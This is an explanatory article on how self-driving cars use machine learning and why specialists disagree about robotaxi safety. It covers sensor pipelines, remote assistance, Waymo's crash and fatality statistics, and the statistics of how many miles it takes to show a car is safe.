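# Why experts disagree about the safety of machine learning in self-driving cars

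## How self-driving cars use machine learning

A self-driving car is one in which computers do some or all of the driver's work. Sensors record the surroundings, and software identifies what is on the road, picks a path, and controls the steering and brakes. Much of that software is built with machine learning, in which engineers show a model a very large number of examples and adjust it until its outputs fit them. Earlier programmers wrote each rule by hand. In *Seeing Like a Sedan*, Andrew Miller traces today's robotaxis back to two Mercedes sedans that the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns fitted with an automated driving system in 1994, and which held their lane on European highways at up to 130 km/h. Miller credits advances in machine learning from 2012 onwards for the later ability to detect cars and pedestrians accurately in camera images. Members of the public now ride in cars with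 nobody at the wheel. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, reports in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that its cars have driven more than 200 million miles this way.

### Driver assistance and automated driving

People use "self-driving" to describe two quite different products. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineers' association SAE International, provides the usual terms for telling them apart. It sorts systems into levels from 0 to 5 by what the machine does and what the human still has to do.

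At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, while a human driver watches the road, handles whatever the system fails to recognise, and remains responsible throughout. SAE calls this "partial driving automation", but it is commonly known as driver assistance. The best-known example, Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", needs constant human supervision. As Miller recounts, Tesla added "Supervised" to the name in early 2024.

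At Level 3, an automated driving system drives the car, but a person must take over on request. At Level 4, the system does the whole driving task and brings the car to a safe stop if a part fails, without a person standing by to take over. SAE counts both levels as automated driving, but the argument over robotaxis concerns systems that don't need a person to take over.

An SAE level describes how driving tasks are divided between the person and the system, and doesn't measure how well the system drives. The manufacturer assigns the level. Under SAE's definitions, a person using a Level 2 system is still the driver even if they stop watching the road.

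Every Level 4 system also has an operating domain, meaning the places, road types, speeds and weather its makers designed it for. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. A robotaxi's domain might be the mapped streets of one city. When the car is about to leave its domain, the system has to detect this and, if no one takes over, stop safely.

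### From the sensors to the brakes

A Level 4 car might be travelling at 25 mph along a city street when a pedestrian behind a van at the kerb is about to step into its lane. Such situations are fairly ordinary. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said the child had minor injuries, and NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation.

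A self-driving car first collects data from its sensors. Lidar sends out laser pulses and measures their reflections to find the shape and distance of surfaces. Radar does something similar with radio waves, measures speed well and works through rain and fog. Cameras capture writing and colour, including the colour of a traffic light. Waymo's cars use all three sensors while Tesla's rely on cameras alone, and the two companies disagree sharply over this choice. The raw data consist of grids of pixel values and clouds of points with distances attached. Nothing in them is labelled "pedestrian", and a pedestrian hidden behind a van may not appear in them at all.

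Perception turns this data into a list of objects. Detection picks out each object and gives it a class (pedestrian, cyclist, van), a position, a size and usually a confidence score. Tracking then links detections of the same object over time to estimate its speed and heading. This takes time. Dickmanns's sedans, for example, had no range-finding sensor and needed several video frames to locate a car that cut in front of them, which was dangerously slow at motorway speed. Modern cars use machine learning for detection, and may use either machine learning or conventional estimation formulas for tracking.

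The prediction stage uses the tracked objects and a map of the lanes and crossings to estimate what each object might do next. It might give the pedestrian a 70% chance of continuing across the lane, a 25% chance of stopping at the edge of the van and a 5% chance of turning back. Nobody can derive these probabilities from physics, so this stage too is usually learned, from recordings of what people on streets did next.

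Choosing a path, which engineers call planning, draws on the predictions, the route and the traffic rules. The output is a trajectory, a series of positions and speeds for the next few seconds. In this case, it would be a hard stop in lane or a swerve if the next lane is free. Some planners score candidate paths with a hand-written formula, some are learned, and many combine the two. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a learned model generates the trajectories in the company's cars, and a separate onboard layer checks them against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo says this layer is also based on AI, so it too is partly learned.

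The last step, control, converts the trajectory into steering angles and brake pressure many times a second and corrects for any drift. This step is mostly ordinary code rather than machine learning, because the equations for a braking car are well known.

### What errors do to the car

If a self-driving car fails to detect a pedestrian, its prediction system doesn't forecast the pedestrian's movements, its planning system treats the lane as clear, and its control system keeps the car at 25 mph. No later stage can correct the error unless another sensor or an independent check catches it. Miller describes two fatal crashes in Florida, in 2016 and 2019, in which Teslas on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran into the sides of white tractor-trailers. US crash investigators found that the vision systems had not detected a white trailer against a bright sky.

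Detection often fails only briefly, but that can be enough to cause a collision. Suppose a pedestrian appears 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 25 mph (11.2 m/s), and the car can brake at 7 metres per second squared, a hard stop on dry road. Braking alone takes about 9 metres. If the brakes come on 0.2 seconds after the pedestrian appears, the car stops with just under a metre to spare. If detection fails for a few frames and the delay grows to 0.5 seconds, the car hits the pedestrian at about 13 mph.

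A false detection adds an object to the list that isn't there, perhaps because of a reflection or a figure printed on the side of the van. The car then brakes or swerves for nothing, which endangers anyone following closely. Engineers set a confidence threshold above which a detection counts. Lowering it catches more half-hidden pedestrians but also produces more false detections. Moving the threshold in either direction reduces one kind of error and increases the other, while a better model or better sensors can reduce both.

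A car can detect and label a pedestrian correctly but wrongly predict that she will wait. It then keeps its speed and loses the same fraction of a second. If it instead predicts that everyone standing near a kerb will step off it, the car stops constantly and can barely get down a busy street.

*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) analyses the safety of a nearly identical hypothetical scene and finds that the danger begins before any of these errors. The hazardous behaviour is following the lane at a speed that leaves no time to brake. The car does this because its specification omitted the fact that the street has hidden areas that can contain people. If the planner assumed that someone might be behind the van, the car would slow down before there was anyone to detect. At 15 mph, on the same assumptions and even with the half-second delay, it would stop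 in under 7 metres.

### Learned and programmed components

Engineers can write some driving rules by hand, such as braking when the distance to the object ahead is less than the stopping distance. A colleague can read that rule, compare it with the requirement behind it and test it at the boundary. No one has managed to write a comparable rule for recognizing pedestrians in an image, given that they may carry umbrellas, use wheelchairs, wear costumes or be hidden behind a van except for their lower legs. So engineers train a model on examples labeled with the right answer. The training procedure compares the model's output with that answer, adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to reduce the difference, and repeats this many times.

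The behaviour therefore comes from the examples rather than from explicit instructions in the code. ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for AI in road vehicles, makes a similar distinction. In the definition that Nolte and colleagues quote from it, an AI model produces its inferences "without being completely defined by human knowledge". When engineers inspect a model, they find a large number of interacting parameters, with trillions in the largest models. The models that run in the car are smaller. Waymo trains large "teacher" models that could not run on a vehicle in real time, then trains compact "student" models to imitate them.

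So there is no complete specification to check the component against. Testers can measure how often a detector is right on examples held back from training, but those examples are also just a sample of streets, and the score may not hold on streets unlike them. Testers also cannot safely assume that a detector that handles two similar images will handle everything in between. Nolte and colleagues point out that the nonlinearity that lets these models fit almost any pattern also means that a slight change in the input can greatly change the output.

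Models also tend to make more errors in situations that were rare in their training data. This problem is called distribution shift, meaning that situations on the road differ from those the model was trained on. Roadworks are a common concern because cones and temporary signs override the lanes that the model has learned to follow. Daniel Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that Waymo recalled its cars in June 2026 after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. This failure is consistent with distribution shift, although an out-of-date map or a badly written rule could also have caused it.

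Machine learning may get too much of the blame here. Nolte and colleagues argue that much of the difficulty comes from the open world, where developers cannot foresee every situation, whatever kind of software they write. Developers who forgot the hidden area would have left it out of a hand-written program too. The argument seems right, and it implies that replacing learned components with programmed ones would not make the list of situations complete. Correcting the omission is different with machine learning, though, because writing a new requirement is not enough and the training data must also contain labelled hidden areas.

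A self-driving car's models may be retrained between software releases rather than as the car drives. At Waymo, software flags poor driving by the fleet, and engineers use those events to retrain the models. The company tests the retrained models in simulation before releasing them to the cars, which drive somewhat differently after each release.

### Separate modules and end-to-end systems

In a system with separate modules, each stage described above is a separate component with its own training data and tests. Waymo says the industry once used one module to detect pedestrians, another to track cars and another to tell when a light turned green. The modules pass each other information that a person can read, such as a list of objects with their positions and speeds. After a near miss with the pedestrian in our example, an engineer can check whether she was on the list. But the planner does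 not receive information that the list has no entry for, such as a glance over her shoulder.

An end-to-end system is a network that engineers train as one piece to turn sensor data into a driving path or directly into steering and braking. They typically train it on recordings of driving, using the driver's path as the right answer. When the network's path differs from the driver's, the training procedure adjusts every part of the network together. The network doesn't have to produce a list of objects, though designers can add one as an extra output. Waymo's competitors are relying more and more on single systems of this kind, according to Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

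Many designs are possible between the two. Waymo trains its components jointly, so corrections flow through all of them as in an end-to-end network, but the components also output objects and road layout in explicit form for the checking layer to use.

### Remote assistance

When a driverless car signals for help, a person at a distance can advise it. SAE International calls this remote assistance and distinguishes it from remote driving, in which the distant person steers or brakes in real time. In one of SAE's examples, a car stops for a large object in its lane. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the system that it can proceed, but the system still does the driving.

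Remote human assistants advise self-driving cars that are stuck or whose software is uncertain what to do. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, and that the software could reject their advice. The median one-way delay was about 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 for those abroad. This is too slow to help a car avoid hitting a pedestrian. Even with a US centre, the round trip takes about 300 milliseconds, in which a car at 25 mph travels more than 3 metres before the assistant has reacted.

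Companies differ in how much control they give remote human assistants. Waymo told Congress that it had never used remote driving on the road and that the closest it had come was prompting a stopped car forward at 2 mph during training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla allows remote driving at up to 10 mph, according to its disclosure in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an inquiry into seven companies by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey. None of the seven would say how often its cars need help. The same inquiry cites a case in which a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it wrong information, so the car's power to reject advice did not help there. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer and one of the industry's most persistent critics, concludes in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas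 Remote Drivers* (2026) that the car and its assistants need to be acceptably safe as a combined system.

### Four questions

Specialists can agree on everything above and still part on four questions.

How often self-driving cars fail depends on what counts as a failure, such as an injury, any collision, or illegally passing a school bus. Rare failures also take many miles to measure reliably.

How safe a self-driving car seems depends on which driver it is compared with. After one of its cars hit a child near a Santa Monica elementary school, Waymo said that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that by its own model a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school*, 2026). The car might look even better compared with an average driver,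 who is sometimes tired or on the phone, but it might look worse compared with a careful parent who drives slowly past a school at drop-off time.

A good safety record may not carry over to new cities and new software. Waymo reported well over 100 million driverless miles in December 2025 and more than 200 million the following August, so a large share of its record is less than a year old, and both the streets and the models keep changing. People who expect more distribution shift give the older miles less weight as evidence about the newer system.

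Waymo thinks a company can show that a system is safe before it carries passengers, and *Safe to Deploy* (2025) announced the publication of the criteria Waymo uses. But Waymo also holds that a system matures only once it is solely responsible for the driving, because driverless operation reveals situations that simulation and human supervision may hide. If so, some of the evidence needed to show that a system is safe will not exist until driverless cars are already on the road.

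## What specialists say about the risk

The specialists quoted below disagree about whether driverless cars are already safer than human drivers, and about how much that would settle, though none of them calls for a ban. Part of the dispute is factual. With enough miles of driving data, researchers could determine whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do. More data won't settle whether a car is safe enough if it injures fewer people but sometimes drives past a stopped school bus, because that depends on the standard used.

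### Injuries and deaths

Waymo's own researchers make the boldest claim. Trent Victor, its director of safety research, told David Zipper, a transport writer at the MIT Mobility Initiative, in January 2026 that the company was achieving "more than a ten-fold reduction in serious injury or worse crashes". *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper's perspective piece for Bloomberg (2026), contrasted the claim with the doubts of several outside researchers. In June, Waymo (2026) put the reduction at 94% compared with human drivers in the same areas.

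Two statisticians outside Waymo largely agree that its cars crash less than human drivers. Eric Teoh works for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. His July 2026 study of four cities found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind people normally report to the police. In Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), he said "they have lower crash rates than humans in the areas they operate", but called crash rates one of many ways to measure safety. Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute, thinks Waymo's cars now drive enough miles to be compared directly with human drivers, and that similar results in different places strengthen the conclusion.

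Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the same university who leads its Mcity research centre, told Zipper that he didn't have enough information to judge. He found the companies' numbers promising but had seen no "unbiased, transparent analysis", and he objected that Waymo controls what it shares. Waymo replied that it publishes its crash and location data. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, a rebuttal of Zipper's article, quotes an interviewee who agreed that outside analysis would be more credible but said that "no one else has picked up the baton". Teoh's study, which came six months after Liu's remarks, partly addresses his complaint because nobody at Waymo wrote it, but it still relied on mileage that Waymo chose to release.

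The gap between the two sides is much narrower on deaths. Matthew Raifman, a road-safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, regards deaths per mile as the most accurate measure available. At the time of Zipper's article, Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles and had been in two fatal crashes, neither of which Waymo directly caused. If each crash killed one person, that is one death per 63.5 million miles, compared with about one per 80 million for American drivers. But a single death can reverse the comparison. Waymo had driven 220 million miles by March 2026. Two deaths over that distance would be one per 110 million miles, which is better than the national average, but three would be one per 73 million, which is worse.

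Raifman agrees that Waymo hasn't driven far enough for clear conclusions. Victor agrees too, and told Zipper that the mileage was too small for statistical conclusions about fatal crashes alone. Waymo therefore groups deaths with serious injuries. Zipper objects that data on serious injuries are more likely to be missing than data on deaths. The objection is fair, but if the missing records mostly involve human drivers, those drivers look safer than they are, and Waymo's real advantage would be larger than it reports.

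Zipper's article is evidence that informed people doubt Waymo's claims, but it can't show how common that doubt is because he chose whom to interview. The doubters aren't pessimistic about the technology. Liu, for example, said he was "quite confident" that self-driven trips would eventually prove significantly safer.

### Failures that crash rates leave out

Several specialists worry about behaviour that rarely appears in injury statistics. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman counts blocking a fire engine, passing a stopped school bus or driving against the traffic as a safety incident even if nobody is hurt. He looks for "risk hot spots", groups of incidents that share a cause or a type of victim, and thinks a hot spot can make a fleet unacceptable even when its overall crash rate is good. Teoh's findings are compatible with this view, since a fleet can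 crash less often than people do and still repeatedly pass stopped school buses.

Liu estimated that about 95% of crashes and disengagements (cases where automated driving has to stop and hand over) happen in situations that are routine for a human driver, but he gave Zipper no data for the figure. If the figure is roughly right, then even if self-driving cars fail less often than people do, some of their failures are ones that people wouldn't make.

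Missy Cummings traces such failures to machine learning itself. She directs the Autonomy and Robotics Center at George Mason University and joined NHTSA as senior safety adviser in late 2021. In her 2023 IEEE Spectrum article, *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she argues that a learned model's failures are hard to predict because its training examples can't cover every possibility. The model also can't tell whether its guess about a scene is good enough to act on, while a person often can, even when the situation is unclear. She concludes that automation moves human error from driving to writing the software, where it can stay hidden until a crash.

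One of her examples is a 2023 crash in which a car from Cruise, General Motors' since-closed robotaxi company, hit the back of an articulated bus. The car's model had used the dimensions of an ordinary bus to estimate where the rear was, and had rejected lidar data that gave the right position. She also cites 758 complaints to NHTSA about Teslas braking for no obvious reason. This evidence establishes that the failures happen, but it is little help in estimating how often they happen per mile, and much of it concerns Cruise and Tesla rather than the cars Waymo runs now. Problems were still being reported in July 2026, when NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the industry about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of police and other emergency crews, according to Claims Journal.

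Cummings has since also objected that a safety record means little without an account of the "human babysitting" behind it. If remote assistants prevent some failures, the crash rate measures the cars and the assistants together. Waymo replied to Zipper that TÜV SÜD, a German auditing company, had found its remote assistance in line with industry practice. The staffing figures Waymo published a month later partly address her objection, but the companies wouldn't tell Senator Markey's office how often their cars request remote assistance.

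In Northeastern Global News' *How safe are self-driving cars really?*, Taskin Padir, a robotics researcher at Northeastern University, calls automated driving a net good. He accepts that the cars will make mistakes, because no system yet accounts for "all the scenarios in the world".

### The choice of human driver

The value of a crash-rate comparison depends on whether the human rate comes from similar driving. Liu told Zipper that Waymo's cars had mostly driven on city streets with limits of 35 mph or less, while people also drive on highways, so he considered the comparison unfair. Mark MacCarthy, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, shares this worry. He told Northeastern Global News that Waymo's cars don't seem deadlier than human drivers but that "it's a leap to say they're safer". Waymo's comparison with human drivers in the same areas addresses some of this worry, but it doesn't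 show how the cars would do on roads they haven't driven.

Koopman adds that a new robotaxi has airbags, stability control and automatic braking, while the human average includes drunk drivers and 20-year-old cars. He also pointed out to Zipper that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for about half of their mileage in California. If they carry one person the rest of the time, they average half a person per mile. Koopman assumes that a conventional taxi also has a passenger half the time, so with its driver it averages one and a half people. Robotaxis that crashed as often as taxis would then hurt a third as many of their own occupants. The argument is sound for occupants, but empty seats can't explain why Waymo also reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

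Passengers in ride-hailing cars, however, wear seat belts less often than people in their own cars. Liu therefore hypothesizes that a robotaxi crash might be deadlier than an equivalent crash in a private car.

Specialists also differ over how good the average driver is. Steven Shladover, a transport engineer who helped found the California PATH research programme at Berkeley, thinks people set a very high standard for software to meet. In early 2024, he wrote in a Scientific American opinion article, *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations*, that American drivers have about one injury crash per 61,000 hours of driving and one fatal crash per 3.6 million hours. That is about seven years of nonstop driving between injury crashes and 411 years between fatal ones. Few complex software systems run that long without a failure. Waymo has driven most of its miles since he wrote the article,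 and if its injury figures hold, its cars have passed the standard for injury crashes in the places they serve.

The law professor Bryant Walker Smith thinks the same drivers have a poor record. Smith (2026), in *Opening Statement of Professor Bryant Walker Smith*, told the US Senate that driving in the United States is twice as deadly as in Canada or Australia. He thinks automated driving could help "if we're careful about it", but Canada and Australia reached their lower rates without large driverless fleets. Both Shladover and Smith can be right, because Shladover is comparing drivers with software and Smith is comparing countries. A car that only matched the average American driver would meet the standard in Shladover's comparison but still leave American roads far more dangerous than Canadian ones.

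Waymo says it aims higher than the average driver. Jain (2026), in *Waymo Says Bar Higher Than Human Driving For Autonomy*, quotes its software chief Srikanth Thirumalai to that effect. The same article reports the view of Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president of AI, that cameras "have enough information already" and that the unsolved part is extracting it. Elluswamy's argument concerns whether a camera-only car can work in principle. It doesn't say how often Tesla's cars crash. On that, Joseph Young of IIHS told Zipper that neither Tesla's nor Zoox's robotaxi service had released enough data to support any conclusion. (Zoox is Amazon's robotaxi company.)

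Zipper would compare total crashes rather than crashes per mile. If automated cars were 20% safer per mile but people drove 30% more, total crashes would rise by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). His percentages are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that automated cars do all the driving. Koopman thinks a car company should answer for the extra driving its robotaxis cause. That is a judgment about standards, separate from the factual question of how much extra driving there will be.

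### New software and new cities

Liu and Koopman both doubt that miles driven on old software are good evidence about new software. Liu asked Zipper whether it makes sense to pool the records of versions 1.0 to 3.0, and Koopman wants companies to "reset the odometer" after major updates. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to an engineers' mailing list, Koopman (2025) adds that each change in where the cars drive may also invalidate earlier experience. Cummings warns of distribution shift when the location changes, since a fleet that moves to a city with different buses may get worse at detecting them.

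One suggestive case is Waymo's software recall in December 2025, which it issued because its cars were passing stopped school buses. Cummings said a flawed update might be to blame. When Zipper asked, Waymo didn't address that possibility directly. Victor said that every major update goes through road tests, simulation and a readiness review.

Waymo's best counterevidence is that its results have held up as it expanded. Waymo reports that its cars had no crashes with serious or fatal injuries in Atlanta, a new city in its analysis, while human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same miles. That result alone is weak, because a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would also have had none about 30% of the time. The reductions there in crashes that set off airbags and in crashes that caused injuries are stronger evidence, because they were statistically significant.

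Flannagan relies on this consistency between cities, but Teoh's results seem less consistent. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports a crash rate 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% below in San Francisco. Teoh's study covers about 50 million miles and counts milder crashes, so the two analyses may both be right about what they measured. But the size of Waymo's advantage seems to depend on the city, at least for ordinary crashes, so the Phoenix figure may not apply in other cities.

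### How Koopman's objections have shifted

Koopman has followed Waymo's record for years, and the emphasis of his criticism has changed. When the fleet was much smaller, he wrote in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that, at its rate of deployment then, the company would need about 20 years without a death to show that it matched average human drivers. He called its statements about already saving lives "hype". Waymo's growth has since made the 20-year estimate obsolete. The two fatal crashes also mean that its record is no longer free of deaths, at least for someone like Koopman, who thinks deaths should be counted regardless of blame.

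In *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman*, a Center for Auto Safety podcast, Koopman separated two claims that Waymo's publicity had combined. He seemed willing to let stand the claim that the cars had fewer minor crashes, but said that at around 25 to 30 million miles there wasn't enough data to know whether they were saving lives. He added that Waymo's technical papers said so too.

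Koopman should not be counted among those who accept the injury figures. On injuries, he says only, in his 2026 essay, that the industry claims fewer severe crashes and has made "some progress" towards fair comparisons. He also says that no company has enough data for a credible conclusion about deaths. In a reply to a reader of his newsletter, he called Waymo's claims "overstated" without saying which ones.

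Koopman now stresses that good figures wouldn't be enough. He treats lower overall harm as a starting point and wants a fleet to meet several other conditions as well, including obeying the rules of the road and not shifting risk onto pedestrians. He was already arguing for multiple constraints in February 2025, in *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* (Koopman, 2025), before Waymo had driven most of its miles. This counts against the suspicion, which someone at Waymo might fairly have, that he changed his standard as the company got closer to meeting it.

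### What would persuade them

Most of these specialists have said what evidence they want, but only some of it could exist before a driverless car carries its first passenger.

| Specialist | Evidence wanted | Possible before driverless operation? | Stated in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victor | More miles, for deaths counted alone | No | Zipper |
| Liu | Raw data, and experiments that control weather and road conditions | The experiments, yes | Zipper |
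| Koopman | About 2 billion miles, for deaths | No | Zipper |
| Cummings | An account of what remote staff do | Only in part | Zipper |
| Teoh | Better national data on automated vehicles | No | Claims Journal |
| Shladover | A safety case that a regulator approves, with test results for each foreseeable hazard | Yes, from supervised road tests | Scientific American |
| MacCarthy | A company that can convince a regulator, which can later withdraw its permit | Yes, with checks afterwards | Northeastern Global News |

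At the 4 million miles a week it reported in June 2026, Waymo would need about eight and a half more years to reach Koopman's 2 billion miles, though a growing fleet would take less. His other demand makes the target harder to reach, because if each major update restarts the count, a company that keeps improving its software may never drive 2 billion miles on any one version. Counting deaths can then settle the matter only if testing also shows that the updates haven't made the cars less safe. Shladover's proposal avoids the wait but relies on developers and regulators to foresee the hazards.

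### Employers and other interests

Many of the people who know robotaxis best have some stake in whether they are judged safe. Victor and Thirumalai work for Waymo, and Waymo employees co-wrote the dozens of peer-reviewed papers that Victor cites. Flannagan is an outside academic, but her comment appeared in Waymo's own announcement, and Waymo had an incentive to choose a favourable one. Padir is also an Amazon Scholar, and Amazon owns Zoox.

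The critics have interests too. Koopman works as a safety consultant and has a new book on the subject. According to GBH's *Philip Koopman*, he also originated UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, and he wants companies to conform to safety standards, among other conditions. Zipper argues for cheaper measures such as speed limiters and safer streets, and that case is easier to make if robotaxis remain unproven.

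Teoh's independence matters most, because the others can cite his work as an outside study. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not how far their cars drive, and only Waymo supplied the mileage he needed to calculate a crash rate. His analysis was his own, but Waymo could prevent another by withholding its mileage. Statements against the speaker's own interest deserve more trust than the rest. Victor's admission about fatal crashes is one of them, since his employer would benefit greatly from being able to say the opposite.

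## How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

Victor and Koopman agree that Waymo hasn't driven enough miles to settle how its cars compare with human drivers on deaths. Koopman wants about 2 billion miles, while a better-known figure, from 2016, is 275 million. Both can be reasonable, because the number of miles needed depends on the claim they have to support.

### A record without deaths

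Suppose a fleet averages R deaths per mile, and every mile carries the same small risk, whatever happened on the others. The fleet should then have about Rn deaths in n miles, and the probability that it has none is e^(−Rn). At one death per 100 million miles, the fleet has a 37% chance of driving 100 million miles without a death. Driving that far without one is therefore weak evidence that a fleet's death rate is any lower than that. The chance drops to 5% over 300 million miles.

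To claim with confidence C that a fleet's true rate is below R, the fleet must drive so far that a rate of R would leave a clean record with a probability of only 1 − C. Setting e^(−Rn) equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives the zero-failure formula:

n = −ln(1 − C) / R

For 95% confidence, the fleet has to go without a death for the distance in which a fleet at the benchmark rate would be expected to have about three deaths, since −ln(0.05) is about 3.0.

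Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied this reasoning to self-driving cars for RAND, an American research organisation. They used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and dividing 3.0 by that rate gives 275 million miles. (In their formula R is reliability, the chance of getting through a mile without a failure, but for rates this low the answer is the same.) At the 50% confidence level that carmakers sometimes use for components, the formula gives 64 million miles, and at 99% it gives 422 million.

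"95% confidence" means that a car no better than the benchmark would produce such a good record only 5% of the time, not that the car has a 95% chance of being safe.

In 2016, 275 million miles seemed out of reach. Google's fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in six years. Kalra and Paddock calculated that even 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would need 12.5 years. Waymo now drives about 50 million miles a quarter and could cover the distance in under a year and a half. But it drives those miles after release, with passengers on public streets, so Kalra and Paddock's main conclusion still holds: a developer can't show by test driving alone, before release, that its car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers do.

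### Showing that a car is better

The figure of 275 million miles only supports the claim that self-driving cars are no worse than human drivers. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) correctly describes it as the distance needed to show that a car achieves at least the human rate of reliability. People sometimes misread it as the distance that would prove the cars 20% safer.

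The figure also applies only if the fleet has no deaths, and a fairly good fleet would probably have some. A fleet with a death rate 20% lower than that of human drivers would average 2.4 deaths in 275 million miles, with a 9% chance of none.

Kalra and Paddock first estimate that it would take about 5 billion miles to show that a self-driving fleet has a death rate 20% lower than human drivers'. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 54 deaths and the fleet about 43. The difference of 11 is roughly the minimum needed to rule out luck in a test at 95% confidence, so the fleet would pass only about half the time. They calculate that it would have to drive more than 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of passing. If its death rate were only 5% lower, it would need 215 billion.

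| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, given a clean record | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of passing | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

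These distances shrink quickly as the improvement grows. By the same formula, Koopman's 2 billion miles would be about right for a fleet with 40% fewer deaths than human drivers. The formula is inaccurate for very large improvements. It gives about 177 million miles for a fleet with 80% fewer deaths, which can't be right, since even a perfect fleet needs 275 million. The error comes from an approximation that Kalra and Paddock recommend only when the expected number of failures is above 30. An exact calculation gives about 580 million miles.

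All of these figures are based on a fixed, known human rate, but Kalra and Paddock point out that the actual rate changes over time and is uncertain. The death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars improved. Allowing for the uncertainty would make every distance in the table longer.

### Waymo's fatal crashes

A fair test of Waymo's record compares it with a human rate that measures the same thing. The national rate is based on deaths, so a two-car collision that kills one person adds one death to it, even though both drivers were in a fatal crash. It is therefore unfair to Waymo to count every fatal crash involving one of its cars and compare the number per mile with national deaths per mile.

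Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS study introduced earlier, provide a closer comparison. From police records in four urban areas where Waymo operated, they counted 4,895 involvements of human drivers in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. Waymo had none in the 50 million miles they studied, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have averaged only 1.1 over that distance, and would have had none a third of the time.

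By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles. At the human rate, about 6.0 involvements would be expected over that distance. If Waymo's cars were no safer than human drivers, the chance of seeing no involvements would be 0.2%, at most one 1.7%, at most two 6.2%, and at most three 15%.

Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes, but at least two are on record:

- In January 2025, a speeding car ran into a line of vehicles stopped at a traffic light in San Francisco, one of them an empty Waymo. A passenger in another car died. Bigad Shaban of NBC Bay Area reported that nobody blamed the Waymo, and that this was the first fatal US collision involving a car with no one in the driver's seat. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* dates it to January 19.
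- In September 2025, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo that was turning into a parking lot, and the impact threw him into the path of another car. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) mentions his death in a note to its review of 78 Waymo crashes up to mid-March 2026.

These match the total of two that Zipper gave in January, though more fatal crashes could have happened since mid-March. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94.8%, which implies 58 expected crashes and 3 actual ones. Waymo's cars have therefore been in two or three fatal crashes, unless a police report is still missing or another fatal crash happened on a freeway, which Waymo's comparison may leave out.

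The result is therefore 6.2% or 15%. Either is some evidence that Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, but neither meets the usual 5% standard. With two crashes, the best estimate of Waymo's rate is 67% below the human rate, and the 95% range is from 96% below to about 20% above.

Waymo explains the same arithmetic with an example about exams. In a district where 30% of pupils fail, a class of 20 would be expected to have six failures, and a class with only one is significantly better than the district. Adding more pupils to the district hardly changes that conclusion, because the uncertainty comes from the small class. Waymo's record on deaths is similar, with six expected, but it has had at least two. So the evidence on deaths is limited because few fatal crashes are expected in Waymo's miles, not because Americans drive trillions of miles each year.

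The human rate is also only a rough match. It covers 2021 to 2024, while Waymo drove most of its miles later, and it includes no data from Atlanta. The San Francisco urban area in Teoh's data includes Oakland and other places where Waymo's cars weren't driving at the time. At least a fifth of the human crashes happened on roads with speed limits above 45 mph, and none of Waymo's did. If Waymo's streets are less deadly and the right expectation is four fatal crashes, the chance of two or fewer rises to 24%. If the right expectation is eight, the chance falls to 1.4%.

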